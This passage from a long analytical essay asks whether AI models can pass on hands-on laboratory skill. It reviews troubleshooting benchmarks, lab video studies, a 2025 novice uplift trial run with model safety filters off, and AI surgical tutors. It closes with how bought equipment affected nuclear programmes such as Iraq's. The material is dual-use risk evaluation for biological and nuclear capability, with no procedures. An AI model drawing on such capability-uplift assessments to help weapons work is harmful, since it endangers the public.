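| ProtocolQA | 108, short answers | 54% (80th percentile) | 43.5% |

The Gryphon result shows less than it seems to. OpenAI counted refusals as correct so as not to underestimate its models, an adjustment that raised the earlier GPT-5.4's score from 65 to 83.8 per cent. With only 60 questions, a lead of four points over the consensus amounts to two or three answers. OpenAI also says the test may be saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

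TroubleshootingBench is more informative, because its procedures aren't available online. In 2025 every model scored below the baseline. Models have improved since then, which is some evidence against Collins and Thorne's claim that they fail on questions nobody has discussed in writing. If models were only good at finding published information, they should also do better on published procedures than on private ones, yet relative to experts, GPT-5.6 did worse on the published ones. The two tests differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence. Also, even when a procedure is private, the general knowledge needed to fix it may be in thousands of papers.

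All these tests measure mostly relational knowledge, because an expert must be able to state the correct answer to each question. For the virology test, other experts also had to review the answers. The questions therefore cover only what people can put into words, even if nobody had done so before. OpenAI describes the Gryphon questions as covering things one learns by asking the right person or trying the procedure, which is close to Collins's definition of relational knowledge. Such a test could not include a condition like the one the Fogbank makers never noticed, because no one would know to ask about it.

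The tests also leave out part of relational knowledge, because whoever writes a question has already picked out the details that lead to the answer. A beginner with a failed experiment has to decide what to report and may never mention the capacitor.

Written tests may capture some collective knowledge, such as a profession's sense of the best way to proceed, but models seem weaker on this kind of knowledge. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, found that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence and worse at guessing what an expert would think most likely or best. This finding comes from an informal look at the failures, and experts may disagree about what is best.

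A low score on these tests would be reassuring, as Ho and Berg point out, but a high one is hard to interpret. High scores are good evidence that models have learned much of the unwritten knowledge that experts can state when asked the right question. To test more than that, evaluators would have to give a model a beginner's whole notebook, irrelevant details included, and see whether it asks about what the beginner failed to record.

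## Laboratory skill on the web: videos, protocols and forums

Like the experts who write test questions, biologists put bench skill into words. They publish step-by-step instructions, answer strangers' questions about failed runs and film their experiments, and much of this ends up on the web. Collins gave several reasons why relational knowledge stays unwritten, and each of these media removes some of them.

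Pipetting is a simple skill that shows the differences. A pipette is a hand tool that draws up and releases a small, exact volume of liquid. In a common teaching exercise, students dispense 100 microlitres of water, about two drops, onto a balance. If they do it properly, the reading rises by a tenth of a gram each time.

### Methods sections and protocols

For a pipetting step, the methods section of a paper would give only the volume. Trained readers need no more than that, but authors are just as brief about harder techniques. According to *Reproducibility2020*, methods sections usually lack step-by-step protocols, and authors sometimes write "as previously described" about a method they have changed. Polychronidou (2018), in *Structured Methods for reproducible science*, complains that readers can follow references back to a paper from decades ago and still not find a full description.

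Online protocol collections remove one of Collins's reasons, the lack of space in papers. In *Protocols.io*, Teytelman, Stoliartchouk and colleagues (2016) introduced a free site for sharing protocols because, they wrote, know-how often stays with the group that developed a method and is too detailed for a paper. A protocol for the pipette might tell the student to press the plunger to the first of its two stops, dip the tip just below the surface and let the plunger rise slowly. To release the water, she presses through the first stop to the second.

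*A guide to open science practices for animal research* explains that readers of such a site can also comment on a protocol and adapt it. This partly answers Collins's point that nobody can write a complete manual because nobody can foresee every question. The author can start with an incomplete protocol and add to it as readers get stuck.

The student still doesn't know what speed "slowly" means, or how the first stop feels under her thumb. If her readings are wrong, she can't tell from the protocol which step she has misunderstood.

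Somebody also has to write the protocol, and others have to read it. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who do hands-on work in laboratories and in the field. One said that nobody likes documenting while they are working and that afterwards they forget parts of what they did. Some laboratories had shelves of binders that often went unread. A protocol site doesn't prevent secrecy either, because authors can leave out whatever they want.

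### Failures and forums

Suppose the student's readings keep coming out too high. She has followed the protocol as she understands it, so rereading it may not help. She describes the problem on a forum, and someone asks whether she is pressing the plunger to the second stop before drawing up the water. This common beginner's mistake makes the pipette take in too much.

An exchange like this deals with what Collins called mismatched salience. The protocol's author didn't think to warn against the mistake, and the student didn't know that the choice of stop mattered. The exchange also leaves a record that links a failure to its cause, which papers seldom contain. Some journals now ask for something similar. In 2022 FEBS Open Bio introduced an article type that includes a troubleshooting section, according to *Innovation and renovation*. But forums can cover more failures because they collect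 them from many people, while an author can list only those he has seen or can imagine.

An answer on a forum may be wrong, and a thread may end before anyone reports whether the advice worked. The student also has to describe her problem well enough for a stranger to recognise it. Hou and colleagues interviewed a researcher who couldn't get help from ChatGPT with a faulty robot because she couldn't put into words how it moved. She would presumably have had the same trouble on a forum.

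Another interviewee, a cell biologist, wanted an AI system that would notice her mistakes and warn the next person who reached the same step of the protocol. Researchers could then learn about earlier failures without searching for the right forum thread.

### Films of experiments

In 2005 Moshe Pritsker, a graduate student at Princeton, tried to repeat an experiment from a published paper and failed, as did a colleague. Pritsker then spent two weeks in the Edinburgh laboratory that had done the original work, and succeeded when he got home. In *How video publication of laboratory experiments will solve the reproducibility problem*, he describes this experience as the origin of the Journal of Visualized Experiments (JoVE), a peer-reviewed journal that films scientists at work.

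It closely resembles the laser story, but it supports the case for the journal less well than he suggests. In Edinburgh he could handle the equipment, ask questions and have people correct him, none of which a film would have allowed.

JoVE, which started in 2006, had published about 4,000 video articles by 2015, and the number of subscribing institutions had risen from 90 in 2009 to more than 800. JoVE's *Video Platform for Research, Teaching and Education* now claims over 30,000 videos, including teaching material, and more than 1,800 institutions. Each video cost around $10,000 to produce, according to Times Higher Education's *JoVE journal’s videos take strain out of new science*. As a cheaper option, University Affairs' *Lab challenge! Same protocol, different hands* recommends that researchers make short videos of just the tricky steps and revise them when viewers respond.

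A film of someone using a pipette shows how fast the thumb comes up and how deep the tip goes. Collins calls this ostensive knowledge, which people convey by showing. A film can also capture details that its makers haven't noticed. A camera in a working laser laboratory in 1971 might have shown the capacitor hanging in its frame, even if nobody there thought it worth mentioning.

Editing works against this advantage. JoVE's crews film for hours and keep about ten minutes, so they may cut a habit that nobody knows is important. Other important steps happen before filming would normally start. beSpacific's *How Methods Videos Are Making Science Smarter*, a repost of a New Yorker article, mentions a fruit-fly experiment that required taking new vials out of their plastic bags early enough to let the stale air escape. A viewer would learn this only if the narrator explained it.

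Videos also convey little of what hands feel. R&D World lists the angle of forceps and the pressure on a scalpel as details that text leaves out, but a camera shows the angle much better than the pressure. The pipetting student can watch a thumb stop moving without learning how much resistance to expect.

### Does video help?

Most of the striking figures come from case studies of JoVE's own product. Pritsker reports that a researcher at Purdue University learned a dissection in two weeks instead of two months after watching a JoVE video. R&D World reports that students at Michigan State University raised their success rate at implanting a catheter from 40 to 90 per cent. Controlled trials in teaching are better evidence, though they test how learners perform rather than how laboratories do.

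*Effectiveness of an educational video as an instrument to refresh and reinforce* describes a trial in which 223 students reviewed a nursing technique, about half from a video and the rest from written instructions. The video group averaged 42.95 points and the other group 36.76, and the best student in each scored 53. The video group's advantage is substantial, but these students had encountered the technique before.

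In another experiment, medical students with no surgical training worked in pairs. *Audiovisual Resources on the Teaching Process in Surgical Technique* reports that instructors had to step in about nine times per pair after the usual teaching, but only about twice when the students had also seen a video. The video prevented many mistakes, but the students still needed someone to catch the rest.

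Video may be about as good as a live demonstration. *Live demonstration versus procedural video* compared the two for a dental laboratory exercise and found average marks of 6.69 with the demonstration and 6.78 with the video. The trial had only 49 students, so it could easily have missed a difference of nearly a point in either direction.

These trials suggest that video teaches a physical technique better than text does. They don't show that video solves the reproducibility problem, which is the claim in Pritsker's title. Testing that claim would mean giving some laboratories a paper, giving others the paper and a film, and comparing how many in each group got a new experiment to work.

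### What reaches a model

A model trained only on text can take in public protocols, comments and forum threads almost whole, unless the developer has removed them. From a film it gets the title, any captions and perhaps a transcript, which speech-recognition software can produce. In one collection, the films last about eight minutes and their transcripts average 1,026 words. The transcript of a pipetting film would probably tell the student to release the plunger slowly, just as the protocol did. Text-only training therefore loses most of what a film adds, except for remarks the narrator wouldn't have bothered to write down.

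To learn from the pictures, a model needs multimodal training, in which it learns to relate images to words. Software divides each picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers, which the network processes together with the text.

Even then, the model may see only a sample of the frames. *SciVideoBench* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 241 JoVE videos, giving Google's Gemini models one frame per second. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 256 frames per video, or roughly one every two seconds for a video of average length. A beginner can let a plunger snap back in a fraction of a second, so the model might see it down in one frame and up in the next, and be unable to tell whether it rose smoothly.

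### How well models read bench work

Deng and colleagues asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.3 per cent right, and 67.0 per cent when it also had the soundtrack. Graduate students in the relevant disciplines, working without reference materials, got 17.4 per cent.

The comparison favours Gemini 2.5 Pro, because that model also drafted the questions, which experts then checked. When the narrator mentioned a crucial quantity that wasn't visible, the researchers could add it to the video as on-screen text. Some questions therefore tested whether a model could read that text, which may also be why the soundtrack added so little. The researchers analysed the mistakes of two older Gemini models and found that about 71 per cent involved misreading what the video showed.

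In *ExpVid*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the skills more finely. They used 390 JoVE videos to test 20 leading models from 2025 or earlier, as well as 15 undergraduates with no background in biomedical science. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash without the pictures to see how much it could guess from the questions. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Undergraduates | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no pictures | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with pictures | Best model |
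|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the tool | 17.5 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 53.1 |
| Recognise the action | 55.5 | 63.4 | 72.6 | 80.8 |
| Put steps in order | 69.8 | 79.6 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Predict the next step | 21.8 | 5.8 | 40.2 | 51.8 |
| Spot the missing step | 45.6 | 16.1 | 24.1 | 27.2 |

Gemini could put steps in order nearly as well without the pictures, presumably by drawing on how experiments usually go. A high score on that task is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret the pictures.

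Of the tasks in the table, spotting the missing step is closest to what a learner needs from a teacher, and it is the only one on which the undergraduates beat every model. Overall, letting models reason at length before answering didn't reliably improve their scores. When Xu and colleagues looked at questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right without such reasoning and wrong with it, they found that the model had often worked out the most logical procedure and lost track of what the video showed. A tutor with this habit would be particularly unhelpful to a beginner, because it would overlook what she did and describe the correct procedure instead.

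Models also have trouble judging physical skill outside the laboratory. *ExAct* tested models on judging people's performance in activities such as cooking, sport and bicycle repair. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55.35 per cent right, compared with 82.02 per cent for human experts. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. However, *LabOPBench* (2026) tested eight multimodal models on 756 expert-written questions about decisions in chemistry and materials science, using real laboratory records, and still found substantial limitations.

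Researchers have also begun to test whether models can make laboratory videos. *LabInstruct* (2026) uses 204 clips from YouTube, its Chinese counterpart Bilibili and two research collections to test instructional videos. *SciWorldBench* (2026) changes one condition of an experiment and checks whether the generated video shows the right result. Generated videos could show a learner exactly the step she was stuck on, but if the model performed badly, they could also make a mistake look convincing.

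### Does the viewer need training already?

A recording may help only people who know what to look for. The undergraduates in Xu and colleagues' study watched professional films made for scientists and named the right tool less than a fifth of the time. Guessing among the four options would have given them a quarter, so they evidently fell for wrong answers that looked plausible. Some might still have copied the movements successfully, since people can use a tool without knowing its name. But they would have struggled to ask for the right tool, or to notice if they had picked up a similar one instead.

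*An Online Repository for Pre-Clinical Imaging Protocols (PIPs)* reports that, across several studies of reproducibility, the best predictor of success was whether the original team took part or could at least be contacted.

The reply is that each new kind of material requires less prior skill. Readers of a paper need to be able to follow a protocol, and readers of the protocol need to be able to use a pipette, but a teaching film can start with how to hold one. According to JoVE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company releases over 500 educational videos a year alongside its 1,200 to 1,400 research videos. Novices seem to value such material, since those in one laboratory trial rated YouTube above any AI model. A recording only has to explain what its viewer doesn't already know, and for common techniques the remaining gap may now be small.

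The pipetting student still needs feel and feedback, and the balance supplies much of the feedback. She is probably repeating one mistake if her readings are all too high by about the same amount, and her hand is probably inconsistent if they scatter. She can practise until the readings settle at a tenth of a gram, and by then she will have learned the feel of the first stop without anyone describing it.

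Few experiments give such quick and clear results. One of Hou and colleagues' interviewees had forgotten how he made each of his devices by the time his supervisor inspected them a week later. When a result takes weeks and the mistake could be at any of thirty steps, a learner can't correct herself this way, however good the recordings are. She needs someone, or something, that can alert her to the mistake while she is making it.

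## Whether an AI assistant can stand in for an apprenticeship

A master catches an apprentice's mistakes as she makes them, demonstrates the work, sets tasks in order of difficulty, and teaches the standards by which other practitioners will judge the result. Even a short course can include most of this. *Development and validation of a Novel 3D-printed mold-based silicone model* describes a course that taught a difficult surgical stitch. Trainees watched a video, then saw an expert perform the stitch on a silicone model and point out common errors. They then practised under supervision, and after each attempt the instructor told them what to change.

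An AI assistant can easily provide some parts of an apprenticeship. It can explain a demonstration or recommend a film of one, and plan exercises that get gradually harder. It has also learned many of a profession's standards from what members publish, but not the ones they share only in conversation. Correcting the learner is harder, because an assistant that receives only text has no information about a failed attempt beyond what the learner has noticed and typed. A photograph shows the result, and live video could show the learner's hands, if the assistant can interpret the footage.

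### Eight weeks without a teacher

Uplift is the improvement a person gets from using a model, compared with an alternative such as internet search. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured it in laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and could read forums but not post on them. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models.

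The five tasks ranged from measuring out small volumes of liquid to growing cells and more advanced molecular biology. They represented parts of a virologist's work without using dangerous viruses. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff trained them only in safety. They could repeat a task as often as they liked, and assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

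Before the trial, Hong and colleagues decided that the main outcome would be whether participants completed three central tasks. Only four people with models and five without completed all three.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
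| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with models did better at cell culture, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a lead at least this large about six times in a hundred. The lead was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A test that also allowed for harm would have roughly doubled both P values. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

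More than half of the beginners in the internet group learned to grow cells with neither a model nor a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Beginners may therefore not need an apprenticeship to learn this skill, at least if they have films, equipment and weeks to practise.

Participants with and without AI models both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. That makes sense if they mostly needed to see the work demonstrated. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

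The trial compared two groups, neither of which had a human teacher, so it can't show how much of an apprenticeship the models replaced. Kathleen Vogel, who had studied how hard it was to repeat the poliovirus synthesis, sat on the trial's advisory board. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for the trial and also had a seat on the board, but had no authority over the design.

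### What the main result excludes

The ratio of 0.79 means people with models completed the three tasks about four-fifths as often as people without them. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few successes. Three more successes in the model group would have raised it to about 1.4.

True ratios from 0.24 to 2.62, the 95 per cent interval, are reasonably compatible with the result. If the internet group's true rate was exactly 6.6 per cent, the models could have lowered completion to 1.6 per cent or raised it to about 17 per cent. So the trial makes a tripling of the completion rate unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a doubling or a large reduction.

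The interval even includes the relative improvement that Hong and colleagues had designed the trial to detect. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish, a ratio of 2.15. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent, a ratio of 2.25, which is also inside the interval. The predictions were wrong mainly because they overestimated how many of the internet group would finish, since the tasks were much harder for beginners than anyone had thought. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

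A standard calculation from the counts puts the true difference between about ten percentage points in favour of the internet group and seven in favour of the model group. The researchers had planned for a rise of almost 22 points, which is well outside that range. The trial is therefore good evidence that models from 2025 didn't enable most beginners to complete this work in eight weeks, but poor evidence about whether models would double the small number who succeed if thousands of people tried. That second question may matter more to someone worried about rare but disastrous misuse.

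Because completion was so rare, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the true effect is positive. This estimate is for success at one similar task, whereas the main outcome was completion of three particular tasks. The combined analysis uses more of the data, but the researchers chose it after the trial, and it assumes that the five tasks are similar enough for results on one to be informative about another.

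The researchers also looked at how far people got before giving up or running out of time. They divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. Together, the results suggest that the models helped modestly, mostly with getting started and making partial progress, but nobody can be confident how large the benefit was.

### The same generation of models at a desk

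In the same month, a study of computer-based work found a much bigger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Their answers were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had results from experts using only the internet, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may favour the novices.

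The effect was much larger in the written test than at the bench, more likely because the tasks differed than because the models did. Both studies used models of the same generation. In a written test, a model can produce the whole answer and the novice only has to pass it on. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so people were sometimes making the models' answers worse. At the bench, the novice still has to put the model's answer into practice.

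Beginners in the laboratory also had to work out what information to give the model, whereas a written problem already includes it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise an incomplete answer or know what to ask next. An expert who tests a model can do both, so she may overestimate how much it would help a beginner.

The models' errors were a problem as well as people's lack of manual skill. One of the advanced laboratory tasks required computer analysis before any handwork, and the models often got the details wrong. People with models asked for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A newer model might fix this even if no one's manual skill improved.

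Some participants may also have used the models badly. On average, participants sent 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded a picture, even though a picture might show a mistake that a beginner can't describe. People who uploaded more pictures, or used the models more in general, did no better at cell culture. But heavy users may have been those who were struggling most, so more skilful use might still have helped.

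### Tutors that measure the hand

Trials in simulated surgery come closer to comparing machine teaching with a master's teaching, because they include human instructors and test physical skill directly. Researchers at McGill University had medical students remove a brain tumour in virtual reality, using handles that reproduce the feel of the tissue.

The earlier trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), divided 70 students into three groups. After each practice operation, an AI tutor told one group how their bleeding, force and movements compared with those of experts. It also graded the work, since students had to reach an expert standard of safety before moving on to handling the instruments efficiently. All 23 students in this group passed the safety stage, and 14 passed the efficiency stage. The second group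 received feedback from senior trainee surgeons who watched remotely, and the third received no feedback.

Another program scored the operations from −1 for a novice to 1 for an expert. By the end of practice, students with the AI tutor averaged 0.14, those with human instructors −0.62 and those with no feedback −0.56. The students with human instructors did no better than those with no feedback, probably because the score rewarded the kind of thing the AI tutor taught, while the instructors didn't know what the program was measuring. Experts also watched videos of a final, more realistic operation without knowing who had taught whom. On average, they rated the AI-tutored group 4.63 out of 7, the human-taught group 4.40 and the no-feedback group 3.86, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

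Two years later the group tested correcting students while they practised. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with in-person instructors, using 97 students. The tutor assessed each student's technique five times a second. If it differed too much from an expert's for at least a second, the tutor gave one of six spoken instructions, for example about how hard the student was pressing. By the fifth practice operation, students with this tutor scored clearly higher, though the system itself was again doing the scoring. On the realistic operation, which everyone did without help, the groups' scores didn't differ significantly.

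Blinded experts rated the students taught by the AI at 4.30 and those taught by people at 4.11, which isn't a significant difference. They rated students who received only their scores after each practice at 3.47, significantly below the AI group. But the two raters' exact scores matched about as often as they would by chance, so these ratings are a rough measure of skill.

One result suggests why a machine might teach some things better than a person. Students with human instructors pressed harder with one instrument than they had before any teaching, which moved them further from the expert level. Their instructors could see the instrument but couldn't feel the force on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* makes the same point about stitching, where supervisors can't gauge force or tension, so they mostly comment on the finished result.

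Later evidence is mixed. Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, reviewed three trials and found no significant difference in technical skill between AI and human instruction, but the individual results varied so widely that the average means little. In one of these trials, by Giglio and colleagues (2025), students with a human expert outscored students with the AI. According to Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, students in that trial did best when an expert used the AI's measurements to decide what to say, and less well when an expert only read out the AI's instructions. Hanna and colleagues found a small advantage for AI tutoring across four studies, but rated the evidence as weak and didn't think it justified replacing instructors.

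A machine can correct a bodily skill if somebody has found a way to measure it. Surgeons probably couldn't have told students exactly how hard to press, but the simulator could record how hard the surgeons pressed. In Collins's terms, the researchers had made part of a somatic skill explicit. They needed a simulator that measures force and a program trained on experts' performance of the same operation. A general-purpose chatbot has neither, and an ordinary laboratory bench doesn't record what a beginner's hands are doing.

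### Can a chatbot judge what it sees?

Without such sensors, an assistant has to rely on pictures. *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably* (Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models could detect improvement in someone's stitching. Five trainee eye surgeons each closed a wound in pig tissue before and after a course. An expert and three models available in May 2026 scored photographs of the stitching from 1 to 5. The expert didn't know which photographs came first.

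The expert's average score rose by 0.82 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose almost as much, by 0.77 points, but the averages for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 rose by only about 0.2. Those two models gave the middle score of 3 roughly 70 per cent of the time. They usually gave the same score when shown the same photograph again, so a learner could easily mistake their consistency for accuracy.

This is only a pilot study, with five trainees and a single expert, who had helped to write the scoring guide. It still gives reason for caution about using a chatbot in place of a master, because feedback that hardly changes as the work improves gives a learner little guidance. Gemini's result suggests that the photographs contained the information and that the other two models failed to use it.

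Live video lets an instructor see more of what a student is doing. *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training* describes a 2024 study in which students watched 80 minutes of films about stitching, practised on synthetic skin, and then had a trainee surgeon correct them over Zoom. They did better when they repeated the task. Some of the improvement may have come from trying again, but a human teacher can probably correct at least some mistakes over video. It is not yet clear whether a language model can do the same.

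In *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, Che, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined trials of AI in clinical training and found that vision-based systems improved skill scores, whereas language models made no significant difference. But the language-model trials mostly covered questioning patients and reasoning about cases, so they provide little evidence on whether a language model could teach handwork.

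### What working scientists would accept

A master also takes some responsibility for an apprentice's mistakes. The scientists Hou and colleagues interviewed worried most about the consequences of an AI error. One neuroscientist spends six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the devices he implants in their brains. Each operation usually takes up to eight hours. An assistant might save him a few minutes, but one piece of bad advice could ruin all of that work.

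Laboratory conditions also make an assistant hard to use. A nuclear fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks from its clean room. A biochemist whose gloves may have cells on them follows a laminated protocol that she can wash afterwards. A neuroscientist keeps phones out of the room because their signals may interfere with his recordings. These barriers don't depend on how much a model knows, and a fixed screen or microphone might remove some of them.

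The objection about standards is more fundamental. A fusion scientist said that there isn't always a clear right or wrong in judging whether data are good enough, and that his colleagues would rather trust another person. Their trust depends partly on who will answer for the decision, so they might not trust even a more accurate model. But these are the interviewees' opinions of AI, and Hou and colleagues didn't test whether a model would have judged the data differently.

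Some researchers had already found an AI assistant useful when they had no expert to ask. A primate researcher used ChatGPT's voice mode to work out how to cut acrylic glass for an apparatus in the field. A psychologist who nearly had to cancel a day of experiments used ChatGPT to trace the problem to a faulty graphics card. Both were skilled researchers working outside their training, and they could quickly see whether the advice worked.

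When asked to design an ideal assistant, most interviewees wanted one that stayed in the background. Several said it should interrupt if they were about to make a serious mistake, such as forgetting to switch on a recording system. Most of the interviewees already had years of experience in their field, and they wanted help with memory and attention more than they wanted a teacher. A beginner would presumably want more interruptions.

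### Newer models and developers' claims

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest and longest of its kind, but it used models from mid-2025. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier bench studies, including work by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, were brief or were pilots with ten people or fewer. They warn against treating their own result as a worst case, because models are improving and people are getting better at using them. No bench trial with models from 2026 has come to light.

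According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic said that its internal trials with novices had found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI published high scores for GPT-5.6 on laboratory troubleshooting, but the model earned them by answering written questions by itself. The scores are reason to expect that it would give a beginner better advice than its predecessors did, but they don't measure how much of that advice a beginner could use.

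To test whether an assistant can replace a human teacher, a new trial would need a group taught by one. It would also need to be much larger or use easier tasks. If about 6.6 per cent of beginners succeed without models, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Starting with cell culture would be cheaper, because enough beginners succeed at it for a smaller trial to show whether a teacher, or a model that watches through a camera, makes a difference.

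## Skill built into machines

A beginner doesn't need a human or AI teacher for a task that a machine can do. Sociologists call it black-boxing when people build a skill into a device, kit or service that others can use without having the skill. A pocket calculator is a black box because people can use it to find square roots they couldn't work out on paper.

Black-boxing is a problem for the uninvention argument. If a manufacturer can build a skill into a product and sell it, a country that buys it might not need experienced teachers or years of practice, and the retirement of a few dozen experts would matter less.

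### Golden hands

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it with an enzyme. Ideally each cycle doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles turn one copy into 2³⁰, or about a billion. If each cycle copies only 90 per cent of the DNA, the total is 1.9³⁰, or about 230 million, roughly a fifth as many. A small fault in technique can therefore spoil the result.

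According to Dennis, each laboratory at first had one technician with "golden hands", who had enough training and experience to make the reaction work. Over time the technique became standard, and laboratories now buy a machine for it. Their staff still need training on the machine, but they don't need to have studied with the inventor.

Some of the technicians' skills became unnecessary. Early users had to add fresh enzyme in every cycle because the heat destroyed it, but they no longer had to once scientists switched to an enzyme that survived heating. Other skills moved to the manufacturers, whose engineers have to know how to change the temperature quickly and evenly. Users also had to learn new skills, such as programming the machine and recognising when stray DNA has contaminated a sample.

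A skill stops being a barrier for good only when nobody needs it any more. If the skill has moved to a manufacturer, people there still have it, and customers depend on the company to keep it. Black-boxing can therefore make a technique both common and fragile, because thousands of people use it but very few could restore it if the machines were no longer sold. This hardly matters for PCR, which has many suppliers, but it could matter a lot for a specialised machine with only one supplier.

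Customers who lack the skill also can't easily tell whether they have bought a good machine. Dennis points out that A. Q. Khan could have sold Libya slightly defective equipment without the Libyans noticing, and that a foreign government could have sabotaged the goods on the way. Gaddafi had already bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could use.

### The objection from bought equipment

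*Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* raises the objection to its own thesis that the early weapons programmes may be a poor guide to later ones, because people have since made some of the tacit knowledge explicit and built some of it into machines that anyone with money can try to buy. MacKenzie and Spinardi call it undeniable that this makes a bomb easier to develop, but they disagree that it removes the need for specialised skill.

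Computers are their clearest example. In the 1940s people did many of the calculations by hand, which took a very long time. By the mid-1990s a buyer could easily afford a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Companies also sold programs derived from the laboratories' own. Other useful equipment was also for sale, but it was harder to buy and more likely to attract attention.

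A program can do the arithmetic, but its user still has to judge when to trust the answer. Dennis reports that 10 to 30 per cent of American nuclear tests were done to check the predictions of design programs rather than to try out a particular weapon. Designers were often happy if a result came within 25 per cent of the prediction. Someone who buys such a program gets the equations but not the designers' experience of seeing it fail, and may trust it too much.

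### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's nuclear programme gave MacKenzie and Spinardi something close to an experiment, because international inspectors examined it in unprecedented detail after the 1991 Gulf War. The programme had high priority and a great deal of money. Its staff had searched the published literature thoroughly and successfully, obtained computer programs relevant to weapons, and bought much of what they needed from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain, Italy, France, Sweden and Japan. Iraq also had ample computing power and a fairly large technically trained workforce.

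After about fifteen years, Iraq still had no bomb, and experts disagree about how close it was. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel" was a lack of skilled personnel, which held back both the production of fissile material and the design of the weapon. Despite all their purchases, the Iraqis had to develop much of the technology themselves. An American weapons designer judged their successive designs primitive but thought each one better than the last. This suggests that the team was gaining skill through practice, and that its purchases had not removed the need for that practice.

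Iraq had plenty of scientists and engineers but still lacked skilled people. General education evidently wasn't enough, even when combined with good equipment. But we can't tell from this how much of the knowledge they lacked was tacit, because some of it may have been specialised explicit knowledge that was secret or that nobody on the team had studied.

The slow progress also has other explanations. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium, which forced the programme to concentrate on separating uranium, generally considered much harder. Foreign authorities intercepted some of its purchases, so Iraq was an incomplete test of what a country can do with bought equipment. Saddam Hussein's fragmented state, which Braut-Hegghammer blames for the failure, would have hampered skilled people too. Finally, the war stopped the programme, which might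 have succeeded given a few more years.

The bombing probably explains more of the delay in producing material than of the delay in design, because the Iraqis could work on a design without any material. By 1991 they still hadn't settled on a practical design, and skill and management are more likely explanations for that than the bombing. Iraq's experience is good evidence that buying equipment and reading everything available isn't a quick way to get a bomb, but weaker evidence that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle.

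Foreign intelligence agencies misjudged how skilled the Iraqis were. Dennis writes that the agencies expected Iraq to start where other countries had left off, but Iraq used a slow method of enriching uranium that the Americans had used during the Second World War. He thinks Iraq might eventually have built a bomb this way but could never have built many. An analyst who looks only at a country's access to modern technology may overestimate its abilities and fail to look for older methods its engineers can use.

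### What numerical control did to machinists

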